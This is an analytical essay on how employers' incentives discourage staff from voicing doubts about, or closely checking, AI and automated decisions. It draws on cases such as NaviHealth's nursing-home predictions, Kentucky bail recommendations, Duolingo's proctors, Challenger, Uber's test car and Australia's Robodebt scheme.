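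The interviews fit the critique better. One product manager said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". When Smith and colleagues asked all 25 interviewees what they or their teams had done to use AI responsibly, almost all described small steps, such as checking a model's output or keeping customers' data out of the model. These steps needed no approval from above and hardly slowed the work. Smith and colleagues noticed that bolder steps, such as delaying a launch, were missing. They thought managers might seldom face decisions that called for such steps, or might not feel able to take them.

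Staff who go beyond voicing doubts and report wrongdoing can suffer serious harm. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 cases from 1978 to 2020, across 15 industries, drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Reporting wrongdoing harmed the person's career in 43% to 57% of cases and helped it in 17% to 30%. The ranges allow for cases with missing information. Employers or others retaliated in 57% to 67% of cases, most often by harassment or unfair dismissal, and at least four of the 30 people received death threats.

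A tester who tells her manager that a chatbot sounds breezy runs less risk than these figures suggest. The lists contain famous cases, in which the whistleblower got the story out and often suffered in a way that made news. At least 90% of the 30 knew the general nature and extent of the wrongdoing, which was often fraud or a breach of safety rules, so they were reporting something much firmer than a hesitation. Still, a tester who has read about people losing their jobs after speaking up may overestimate her own risk, and she will act on that estimate.

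### Moral fatigue and the expectation of being ignored

Whistleblowers were about as likely to doubt that anyone would act as they were to fear retaliation. Beri and Baker found clear signs of such doubt in 40% of cases and of fear in 43%. Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside the organisation, but by their last report at least 83% had gone to someone outside it. Many had presumably found that telling their managers achieved nothing.

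Repeated failure can also wear people down until they stop trying. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Malone-Gawu, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, describes this as emotional and moral fatigue. The dissertation draws on interviews of 45 to 75 minutes with nine AI practitioners, though its table of participants lists ten. One of them said, "You get tired of bringing up fairness when every meeting ends with KPIs" (key performance indicators, the figures a company uses to judge its progress). Women and members of racial minorities reported more strain when colleagues expected them to speak for everyone the product might exclude. "You end up being the conscience in the room, and that gets heavy," one participant said.

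Being the regular dissenter can weaken a person's influence as well as tire her. Hirschman discussed American officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in government as its recognised dissenters. Their colleagues knew in advance what they would say and could discount it, while the officials felt they had done their duty. A tester who objects at every launch meeting may end up in the same position, even if some of her objections are excellent.

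Under the speaking rule, fatigue could set in without any threat. Suppose a tester starts out thinking she has a 20% chance of changing a decision, and is as confident in that estimate as if she had seen one success in five past cases. She loses 15 points by speaking and the fix is worth 100, so she speaks. After two refusals, she has the equivalent of one success in seven cases, and her estimate falls to about 14%. The expected benefit is now about 14 points, less than the 15 she would lose, so she stops speaking. Her manager may have had good reasons for both refusals, and he will probably assume from her silence that she is satisfied.

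Malone-Gawu reports fatigue as a supplementary finding and did not set out to study it. The participants came through professional contacts and referrals, so they may care more about fairness than most practitioners do. One of them had a better experience and described a company that had successfully built ethics checks into its development cycle. The study is a reason to look for fatigue among AI testers, but it is far too small to show how common it is.

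### What public dissent can show

Staff at AI companies have repeatedly voiced doubts. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, and Google later decided not to renew the contract. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks from advanced AI. Robinson's essay and the other employees' statements of 2026 are more recent examples. Testers at OpenAI also raised doubts internally about the GPT-4o update before its launch.

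All this fits the claim that silence depends on the firm, the person's position and the subject, and counts against the claim that AI companies silence everyone. A letter with thousands of signatures carries little risk for each signer and is more likely to succeed than one person's complaint, so under the speaking rule it should attract people who would never object alone. At least a third of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers were executives, who know more and may find it easier to be heard. Public dissent also tends to concern large subjects, such as weapons or catastrophe, and someone who would sign a letter about drones might still not tell a product manager that a chatbot's tone feels wrong.

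Staff who dissent publicly may still be afraid. The four people who signed the 2024 letter while still working at OpenAI did so anonymously. Until that year, OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Widder and colleagues point to Meredith Whittaker and Timnit Gebru, who both left Google after challenging it over issues including military work and the harms of large language models. Many of the best-known critics spoke as they left or afterwards, when they no longer had a promotion to lose. Hirschman would recognise the risk that each departure can leave the company with one fewer person willing to object.

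Nobody can work out how many employees have doubts from how many voice them. If 20 employees of a company with 3,000 staff criticise it in public, perhaps 30 had serious doubts and most of them spoke, or perhaps 1,000 did and only 2% spoke. A company with more visible dissent than another may have more problems or may be a safer place to mention them, as with Edmondson's hospital units. Most academic research on voice doesn't help either. *Employee Voice and Silence* (Morrison, 2022), a review of 158 papers, defines voice as informal communication to people higher up, which excludes whistleblowing to outsiders.

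To find out whether testers withhold doubts, a company could ask each one privately, just before a launch meeting, whether they would release the model, then compare the answers with what they say in the meeting. If the private answers contain many more doubts, the testers are withholding them. If the company did this for launches with tight and loose deadlines, it could also see whether pressure for speed widens the gap. Neither Widder and colleagues nor Smith and colleagues made that comparison, so the link between launch incentives and silence at AI companies is plausible, but the evidence for it is mainly what a small number of people said about their own work.

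## People paid to check AI outputs

A tester who doubts a launch has to persuade a manager. A loan officer who doubts a software recommendation can usually voice that doubt by overriding it, and if she stays silent, she approves a decision she distrusts. She may also never have the doubt, because she has stopped looking closely. The critique's third premise concerns doubts that staff keep to themselves, but the bank is no better off when staff don't form doubts at all.

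### Why rare errors make checking expensive

As AI systems become more reliable, employers may have to pay more to keep people checking them. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton.

Suppose a loan officer can check each of the software's recommendations, and a thorough check always reveals an error if there is one. She values the effort of one check at *c* and earns a reward *B* for each error she catches. If the software is wrong in a fraction *p* of cases, each check earns her *p* × *B* on average, so checking is worth the effort only when *B* exceeds *c*/*p*. If she values the effort at $2, the reward has to exceed $20 when 10% of recommendations are wrong, and $200 when 1% are wrong.

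A $200 reward for each software error an officer catches need not cost the bank more overall than a smaller reward did when the software was worse, because the bank would pay it a tenth as often. But the bank would have to confirm every error she reported, and so large a reward would tempt her to "correct" sound recommendations. Many employers pay for accurate final decisions instead. An officer who approves every recommendation then earns the same as a careful one in 99 cases out of 100, so the bank has to pay more than $200 for every correct decision to make checking worthwhile. A little over $20 was enough when the software was worse.

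*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that the problem affects any pay scheme that rewards accuracy, including random spot checks, bonuses for a high overall score and comparisons with other reviewers. Under all of them, the minimum average payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as errors become rarer. If pay rises by a fixed amount for each correct answer and the worker doesn't mind risk, that payment grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the error rate. Under other schemes it may grow only in line with the logarithm of 1/*p*, which doubles when errors fall from 10% to 1%. A well-designed scheme might therefore make the problem much smaller.

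The proof assumes that an employer can't make pay negative. A bank that could fine the officer $200 for each error she missed would seldom have to collect, and the threat of dismissal works partly like such a fine. The model also leaves out professional pride, but pride, too, gives her less reason to check when errors are rarer. Suppose the officer gets no bonus but would value saving an applicant from a wrongful refusal at $50. If 10% of cases contain errors, checking a case is worth $5 to her on average, more than the $2 of effort it takes. If the error rate falls to 1%, checking is worth only 50 cents, and she may stop even though she cares about applicants as much as before.

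An experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua fits this prediction. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. Those with high-quality AI advice became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality advice or none, according to Ethan Mollick, whom Collins (2024) quotes in *Human-AI collaboration*. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, also see existing incentives as a structural cause of overreliance on AI advice.

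Bastani and Cachon conclude that it may be reasonable for an employer to delay a better system, accept its occasional failures without human review, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps people alert. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) had shown in theory that an employer who wants human effort may invest less in making its AI reliable. But more reliable software can improve the final decisions even if people pay less attention. If the software errs in 10% of cases and an alert officer catches half of the errors, 5% of decisions are wrong. If it errs in 1% of cases, only 1% are wrong even if the officer checks nothing. The lost attention matters most when the few remaining errors are very harmful, or when the software starts to fail more often and nobody notices.

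Yin and colleagues propose planting errors for reviewers to find. If 5% of the officer's files contain a planted error, a bonus of just over 20*c* for catching one makes checking worthwhile no matter how rarely the software itself fails. She must not be able to tell planted errors from real ones, or she will check only the files that look like tests.

### What a cap on overrides lets through

An employer can also discourage overrides directly. Suppose a bank's software is wrong in 5% of cases and the bank lets officers override no more than 1% of its recommendations. In 1,000 cases there are 50 errors and at most 10 overrides. Even if all 10 overrides correct errors, 40 errors, or four in five, remain. If half of the overrides are mistaken, the officers correct five errors but reverse five correct decisions, so applicants as a group are no better off than if nobody had checked.

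The officers could prevent more than a fifth of the harm by saving their overrides for the worst cases. But an officer who has used up her allowance by the 20th has to approve any bad refusals she sees for the rest of the month.

The cap also hides the problem from the bank. Its records show that officers agreed with the software at least 99% of the time, which a manager could easily mistake for evidence that the software is right 99% of the time. The bank might then keep the cap because of this agreement rate, even though the cap produced it.

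### NaviHealth's targets for nursing-home stays

The best-documented case of a target that held staff to an algorithm's output comes from American health insurance. UnitedHealth, the country's largest health insurer, bought NaviHealth in 2020. NaviHealth manages care after a hospital stay for people in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the government's Medicare insurance for older people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home by comparing them with six million earlier patients. A case manager gathers the patient's records, runs the algorithm and can ask for a longer stay. A physician reviewer makes the final decision about payment.

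Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news site STAT, obtained internal documents that set out case managers' performance goals. In 2022, case managers were supposed to keep the total length of their patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's estimate. In 2023, NaviHealth narrowed this to less than 1%. If the algorithm estimated 100 days in total for ten patients, they could stay for about 101.

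This target covers total days, so it is less strict than a 1% cap on overrides. A case manager could keep one patient five extra days if another left four days early. The 2023 target also counted short stays, in which patients soon returned to hospital or chose to recover at home. If the estimates were too long as often as they were too short, staff could in principle meet the target and still give everyone enough time. But if patients needed 5% more time than predicted on average, those ten patients would need 105 days, and four of the five extra days would exceed the target. NaviHealth could not cite any peer-reviewed study of its estimates' accuracy.

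Former case managers told Ross and Herman that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said NaviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this target. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload. Another case manager had 27 patients, and in one recent week had 40, which was too many to process properly. Case managers were therefore under pressure both to work quickly and to agree with the algorithm, and preparing a case for a longer stay takes time.

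In 2021, several staff complained in internal messages that NaviHealth had cut off payment for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one physician reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". Lynch and two other former case managers said the company refused most of their requests for longer stays, and that case managers were sometimes afraid to ask. If they are right, staff raised fewer doubts and reviewers disregarded many of those they did raise, so both parts of the third premise held at NaviHealth.

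According to one training document, when a nurse said a patient wasn't safe to leave, case managers should explain that the algorithm compared similar patients. The document included the question, "Why would this patient be any different?" That is a good question to ask someone using contextual judgment, provided the answer can change the decision. A NaviHealth spokesperson said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay.

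UnitedHealth rejected claims that NaviHealth used the tool to deny care or gave employees incentives to do so. It said medical directors made adverse decisions under Medicare's criteria and it judged staff on many factors. According to NaviHealth, the 1% target used company-wide data, didn't apply to any individual patient's care and only prompted supervisors to look more closely when someone missed it.

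NaviHealth was also addressing a real problem, because nursing homes had long made money by keeping patients longer than necessary, and most patients would rather be at home. One former care coordinator supported the algorithm for that reason, and several former employees blamed how managers applied it. The article about the 1% target relied on documents and only three former employees, who can't show how often the target changed a patient's care. Other large insurers, including Cigna, have bought similar prediction tools, but that doesn't show they require their staff to keep to the predictions.

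Patients and their families have sued UnitedHealth and NaviHealth. According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a judge dismissed several of their claims because federal law overrides them, but let them argue that UnitedHealth broke contracts under which clinical staff and physicians would decide insurance claims. When the plaintiffs asked who had developed the nH Predict tool, UnitedHealth objected that the request rested on the "faulty premise" that it uses the tool to decide coverage. The court left that dispute for later.

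The March 2026 order could eventually provide much better evidence about incentives, because it requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents from November 2017 onward about how it evaluated, paid and disciplined care coordinators and medical directors. The plaintiffs can compare how the company treated staff before and after it began using the algorithm in 2019. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after that change. A higher rate doesn't prove that the extra denials were wrong, since the insurer might previously have paid for unnecessary care.

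In August 2026 UnitedHealth was still trying to add a new defence. The plaintiffs opposed this as more than a year late (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). Under the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action on behalf of other patients, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027.

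### Following a recommendation to avoid blame

Reviewers may follow software they doubt even when nobody sets them a target. Suppose a loan officer thinks there is a 60% chance that a recommendation is wrong. She expects 10 points of blame if she wrongly overrides it, but only 2 if she wrongly follows it, because she can point to the software. On average, overriding therefore brings 4 points of blame and following brings 1.2. If she wants to minimise blame, she will follow the software even though she thinks it is probably wrong, and would override it only if she were more than 83% sure it was wrong.

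Kentucky's courts provide unusually good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information. Judges there decide whether a defendant must put up money to leave jail before trial. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) covers about 131,000 of these decisions from 2011 to 2013. Throughout, a simple checklist rated each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested as low, moderate or high. From June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the court officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

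The law didn't change how the checklist calculated risk. If judges used the recommendation only to learn about a defendant, it should have made no difference to those who already knew the risk level. Yet release without money bail became about 50% more common among low- and moderate-risk defendants, compared with the trend for high-risk ones. The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, so some of that increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the other 20% or so, the recommendation itself made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common among defendants near the boundary between moderate and high risk.

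Albright's explanation is that judges want to avoid blame. Everyone can see the mistake if a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can find out whether a person kept in jail could have been released safely. A recommendation to release lets the judge share responsibility with the legislature. Albright also mentions a prosecutor in Milwaukee who faced calls for removal after a defendant received a low bail that didn't fit the risk assessment.

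Albright measured judges' decisions, however, and inferred the role of blame. Some judges may have become more lenient because they thought the legislature spoke for the public, or because following the recommendation spared them from giving a reason. The study's evidence that information is not the whole explanation is stronger than its evidence that blame is the right one.

Protection from blame can also improve decisions when the recommendation is better than the judgment it replaces. Kentucky's judges had a reason to jail people who were probably safe to release, because they feared making a visible mistake, and the recommendation reduced that fear. The same protection would do harm at a bank whose software wrongly refuses applicants, because officers would feel safe approving the refusals.

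### Reviewers who must find their own evidence

Some reviewers accept bad recommendations because their instructions don't say what they have to establish for themselves. Duolingo runs an online English test that universities use for admissions. Software flags test takers whose typing suggests they are copying a text instead of composing one. A human proctor then watches the recording and accepts or rejects the flag.

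Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, secretly attached fake alerts to 170 old recordings in which neither the software nor the proctors had found cheating. The proctors rejected only half of the fakes. According to Lee (2026), in *Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval*, they scored above 90% on the company's measures of accuracy, so they were not generally poor at the job.

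Duolingo then rewrote the instructions. The old version listed irregular typing as a sign of cheating, so a proctor could cite the same pattern that had triggered the alert. The new version removed that sign, added the presence of an outside source to copy from, and told proctors to reject an alert unless they saw suspicious behaviour in the video. In a second test with 170 other recordings, proctors rejected 71% of the fake alerts. But they also rejected more of the software's real alerts, 13% compared with 9%.

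Some of those extra rejections were probably correct, because real alerts can be wrong too. If 100 of every 1,000 real alerts were false, and proctors treated those 100 as they treated the fakes, the new instructions would lead to 40 more rejections, of which 21 would clear innocent people and 19 would clear cheats. That may well be worthwhile, since an accusation can lose someone a university place or a visa. But the 10% is invented, and real false alerts may be harder to spot than fake ones because the typing really did look odd.

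The two tests were about five months apart and Duolingo didn't assign proctors to the instructions at random, so something else may have contributed to the change. Still, the result weakens the case for blaming incentives alone. Duolingo changed neither the software nor the screen that proctors used, and Belzak and colleagues report no change in pay. Clearer instructions may have been enough to make many proctors check more carefully. They may also have changed who would be blamed, because a proctor who accepted an alert without evidence was now breaking a rule.

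### Targets for using AI and the review of AI-written code

Some employers now reward staff for using AI in their own work. Scott Snyder, a senior fellow at Wharton who favours such incentives, writes that Amazon and JP Morgan link promotion to successful use of AI, and that Walmart and Pfizer adjust bonuses based on AI-related measures. He gives no sources for these examples and says very few companies have changed their incentives so far.

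The case for such a reward is reasonable. Employees who save time with AI may hide it for fear of getting more work or losing their jobs, and an engineer who never uses a coding tool can't learn where it fails. But Snyder also warns that companies that count minutes of use, prompts or lines of code will get superficial adoption.

A target for how much work AI does can act as a cap on overrides. Suppose a software company wants AI to write 80% of its code. An engineer finds a draft from the tool hard to follow and would rather write that part by hand. Doing so would lower her score, so she has a reason to accept the draft despite her doubts, even though nobody has told her to approve bad code.

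The amount of code matters as well. If a team used to produce ten changes a week and a colleague spent half an hour reviewing each, reviews took five hours. If AI triples the number of changes, the same care takes 15 hours, and a reviewer who still has only five can spend ten minutes on each. Under the multitask model, the company should expect more use of AI and less careful reading, because it measures only the use of AI. The contracting problem also gets worse as the tools improve, because the reviewer reads more good code for every fault she finds.

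Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, studied a large Danish software company a year after it began promoting AI. The company had appointed "AI ambassadors" and given staff an "AI maturity model" for assessing their own use. In 21 interviews, staff described a heavier mental workload and anxiety about answering for work that AI had produced. The researchers found little opposition to AI itself. They concluded that pressure from the maturity model, expectations of efficiency and unclear rules made the strain worse. They advise companies to keep AI adoption separate from measuring individuals, and to recognise checking as real work.

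The study covered only one company and measured how staff felt, not how many faults they missed. Testing whether targets for AI use weaken code review would require comparing similar teams with and without them. DORA's surveys found that greater use of AI was associated with less stable releases, but they don't separate teams that had targets from teams that just liked the tools.

The way a tool presents its work may matter as much as the target. Lee, who works on security for Duolingo's test, describes two opposite designs that lead to automatic approval. In one, a coding agent changes so many files at once that the developer can't take in all the changes and approves them anyway. In the other, the agent asks permission for every small step until the developer clicks yes out of habit. Lee recommends that agents state their assumptions early and divide the work into pieces a person can sensibly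 review.

Records of approval can also mislead managers. If a developer accepts a suggestion and deletes it ten minutes later, a system that logs only acceptances counts it as a success. A company with a target for AI use may therefore meet the target while its engineers rewrite the code the AI suggested.

### When a limit on overrides is defensible

Employers have good reasons to worry about letting reviewers freely override a tool. Simple formulas usually do at least as well as expert judgment when both have the same data, and reviewers who overrule a good tool can easily do more harm than good. If, for example, reviewers correct 60% of a tool's errors but also overturn 10% of its sound decisions, the net effect depends heavily on how accurate the tool was.

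| Tool's error rate | Errors before review | Errors corrected | Sound decisions spoiled | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 95 | 115 |
| 30% | 300 | 180 | 70 | 190 |

The same reviewers more than double the good tool's errors but remove over a third of the poor tool's errors. They would reduce the good tool's errors only if they wrongly changed fewer than about 3% of its correct decisions.

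Bail decisions suggest that this danger is real. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and others, whom Albright cites, estimated that jails could hold 42% fewer people with no increase in crime if an algorithm made the decisions. Unrelated events can also sway judges. In another study Albright cites, they became harsher after someone other than the defendant was arrested for a violent crime in the area.

Overrides can also be unfair. The Intercept (2020) described a 2019 study which found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate risk score and demand cash bail when the defendant was Black. No one oversaw how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them. By early 2016, more than half of the reform's initial benefit had disappeared as judges returned to their old habits.

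Reviewers can be just as unfair when they agree with the software. In Duolingo's first test, proctors rejected 68% of the fake alerts about Western test takers but only 18% of those about Chinese test takers. After the new instructions, they rejected 87% and 71%, respectively. Each group had only 17 to 30 people, so the exact gaps are uncertain. But a target for agreement with the software would have made the first result worse by rewarding proctors for accepting false accusations.

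An agreement target is defensible when the employer has checked the outcomes of both overrides and agreements and found that the overrides made decisions worse. The allowance for overrides should also be at least as large as the tool's error rate on current cases. A smaller allowance, such as the 1% cap, guarantees that some errors get through. Reviewers also need a way to exceed the allowance when they have information that the tool lacks, such as that a patient has nobody at home to manage a drip. A bank that has tested its software on thousands of repaid and unpaid loans might meet these conditions, although it would have to approve some applicants whom the software rejected to learn whether they would have repaid.

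On the public evidence, NaviHealth's target did not meet them. The company had published no test of the algorithm's real-world performance. The algorithm based its predictions on how long earlier patients had stayed, which isn't the same as how long they needed to stay. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that people sometimes leave a nursing home because they can't afford to stay. An algorithm that learns from those departures will predict short stays for similar patients. UnitedHealth also saved money when stays were shorter, so it had less reason to look for predictions that were too short.

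A less risky use of the override rate is to decide whose work to examine. If one loan officer overrides 20% of recommendations and her colleagues override 4%, she may be careless, she may have unusual applicants, or she may be the only one reading the files. A manager can find out by reviewing samples of her cases and theirs.

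## What official inquiries found about schedule pressure and overruled doubts

Much of the evidence about what employers reward comes from people who chose to talk to researchers or reporters. After a disaster, official investigators can demand an organisation's records and question its managers under oath, so their findings are a better test of the critique's fifth premise, that decisions are worse than they would be under other incentives. This section covers the loss of a space shuttle, a death caused by a self-driving test car and an unlawful welfare debt scheme. Only the car used AI, but in each case an organisation under pressure went ahead despite a risk that someone could have recognised.

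### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments. On 28 January 1986 a seal failed and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident used testimony to reconstruct the evening before the launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had learned that the temperature at the launch site would fall well below freezing overnight. The coldest booster seals on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had got past two of them. Cold rubber is stiffer and closes gaps more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, compared it to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

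On a conference call with NASA, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting until the seals were at least as warm as on that earlier flight. NASA's managers objected. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the damage was much worse on the cold flight, but when someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. George Hardy of NASA said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, reportedly asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?"

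Thiokol's staff then left the call for half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. By Boisjoly's account, a senior manager told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Thiokol's managers rejoined the call and recommended a launch. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

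Lund later explained that Thiokol normally had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that night its staff found themselves trying to show that it wasn't. He said "we couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work". Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that such proof was impossible. Five of the seals held even on the flight that killed the crew, so a prediction that they would all fail would have been wrong.

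The two sides also had different delays in mind. Early in the evening, Thiokol's staff thought the launch should wait until noon or the afternoon. Mulloy testified that he was objecting to a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch, which might have kept the shuttle on the ground until April. If losing the shuttle was 1,000 times as bad as waiting half a day, a 0.1% chance of disaster was enough to justify the wait, provided the danger would pass with the cold. Justifying a wait of several months would have required much stronger evidence. Nobody seems to have considered whether to fly that morning separately from whether to adopt a permanent rule.

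The people with final authority never heard the argument. Mulloy called the head of the shuttle programme, Arnold Aldrich, at about 11.30 that night about the booster recovery ships. He didn't mention the seals because he thought his own level of management had settled the matter. The launch director, Gene Thomas, testified that he would not have launched if he had known. Hindsight may have influenced his testimony, which he gave after seven people had died, but the commission also thought it likely that a clear statement of the engineers' doubts would have prevented the launch that day.

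The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position "in order to accommodate a major customer". A U.S. congressional committee found that NASA's drive for 24 flights a year "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations". But Jerald Mason, the Thiokol executive who had called for a management decision, testified that NASA's remarks had little effect on his thinking. The commission's findings are good evidence that commercial and schedule pressure contributed to the decision, although we can't know what Mason would have decided if the customer had been less important.

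### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the accident because she thought it was a case of misconduct. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), she describes how more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents changed her mind. The commission had criticised Mulloy for waiving a formal constraint on launches six times in a row. Vaughan found that he had followed the rules, because such a constraint required an extra review but did not ground the shuttle, and a waiver was the signed record of an exception made after that review.

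She called what had gone wrong the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people gradually come to treat a departure from what they expected as normal. After flights, engineers found damage to seals and recognised it as a possible danger. They analysed it, concluded that the seals had enough margin to survive, and formally accepted the risk. When the next flight returned safely, the damage they had accepted became the standard for judging the next case. Over several years they accepted more and more damage, although nobody had ever decided to fly with seals in that condition.

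Vaughan gives three reasons why this continued. Each safe return strengthened a shared belief that the joints were safe. Engineers and managers also saw compromises between cost, schedule and safety as an ordinary part of the job. Finally, people received less information at higher levels of the organisation. Engineers at the lowest level of review argued over thick packs of charts for a whole day, but the top level got two pages and ten minutes.

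The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves written the analyses that supported earlier flights, so this was not simply a case of greedy managers overruling conscientious engineers. When the engineers objected the night before the launch, their case fell short of their own profession's standards because they had observations but too few numbers. Boisjoly disliked Vaughan's account and told her, "You make us sound like puppets."

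Vaughan's findings support the critique's claim that harm doesn't require bad intentions, but they make the role of rewards harder to isolate. One booster manager told her that he had spent far more time on faulty parachutes than on the joints, because NASA lost expensive boosters when the parachutes failed. Damaged seals, he said, "didn't have serious economic consequences". He was responding to an incentive, though probably without seeing it as a choice between money and safety. A bonus for caution on the night before the launch might have changed little, since nearly everyone already believed that the seals were safe enough.

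In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth because a piece of foam had damaged its wing during launch. Vaughan found that NASA had gradually grown used to foam breaking off, much as it had grown used to a different fault before the Challenger accident in 1986. The recurrence after 17 years suggests that replacing the managers of 1986 would not have solved the problem.

### Uber's test car in Arizona

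On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes to prevent more of them and does not assign blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the probable cause as the inattention of the car's operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. It also lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors and attributes them to an inadequate safety culture.

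Uber had removed several protections before the crash. It switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking during self-driving because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Uber's software didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each change erased the record of her movement. Once it detected an emergency, it delayed braking for a second in case of a false alarm. When Volvo later simulated the crash, its standard system avoided hitting her in 17 of 20 versions and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

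The clearest link to speed is Uber's decision to put one person in each test car instead of two. Until autumn 2017, one person watched the road while another recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet. It told the NTSB that this was an operational decision that let it run more test cars. Some competitors, including Cruise, still used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

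On her last trip, the operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards her phone. If a second person had looked away just as often, independently of her, they would both have been looking away at once only about 12% of the time. A colleague beside her would probably also have stopped her from watching television.

Uber's rewards did little to correct this. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, the company based operators' bonuses on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. The operator in the crash earned one for the last quarter of 2017. Uber had a camera pointed at her, but investigators found no evidence that anyone watched its recordings before the crash. Uber's stated values included "a bias for action" and "bold bets", but also doing the right thing and valuing ideas over hierarchy, so they are weak evidence of what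 its managers rewarded.

None of the NTSB's findings concerns managers overruling an employee's warning, though that doesn't prove that nobody gave one. The case is better evidence that the company failed to use its operators' contextual knowledge. Operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained them to expect it. Yet the engineers designed the software on the assumption that pedestrians wouldn't do it.

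### The Robodebt scheme

Robodebt was an automated system that the Australian government used from 2015 to recover supposed welfare overpayments. It relied on *income averaging*, which spreads a person's yearly income evenly across the year. Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging her $26,000 income over the whole year makes it look as if she earned $1,000 every fortnight, including those when she correctly reported earning nothing, so the system calculates that she owes money. She then has to find old payslips to dispute the debt.

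The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that income averaging, as the government used it, was inaccurate and unlawful. Officials had doubts from the start. Tenille Collins, an assistant director at the Department of Human Services, worried in 2014 that nobody had tested the proposal with policy or legal experts or with people outside the department. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) recounts that her director, Jason Ryman, shared her reservations but felt pressed for time.

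In November 2014, lawyers advised the Department of Social Services that the proposed averaging was not lawful. The commission found no evidence that anyone told Human Services, the department designing the scheme, at the time (LSJ, *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*). Mark Gladman, a Human Services lawyer, told the commission he had raised concerns in 2017 (InDaily, *Govt robodebt legal advice ‘lame, unconvincing’*, 2023). In September 2017, the Social Services legal team asked for advice that would justify the averaging already in use. The commission called the departments' legal teams "compromised" (Neilson, *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, 2023).

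The government kept the scheme until 2019, despite several official inquiries and many tribunal decisions against averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. In 2020 the government settled a class action and cancelled every debt that relied on averaging. The royal commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

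It is fairly clear that the government rewarded speed and savings. In the preface to the final Robodebt report, which appears in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, described a rushed launch and the lengths to which public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings". She also found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Robodebt is therefore weaker support for a purely structural critique, because some of the people involved knew of a problem and concealed it. The early doubts of Collins and Ryman fit the critique better, because a deadline was enough to move the proposal forward without anyone lying.

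### Burden of proof, access and paperwork

| | Challenger | Uber | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to prove their case | Engineers, that the launch was unsafe | Nobody, before Uber cut to one operator | Recipients, that they owed nothing |
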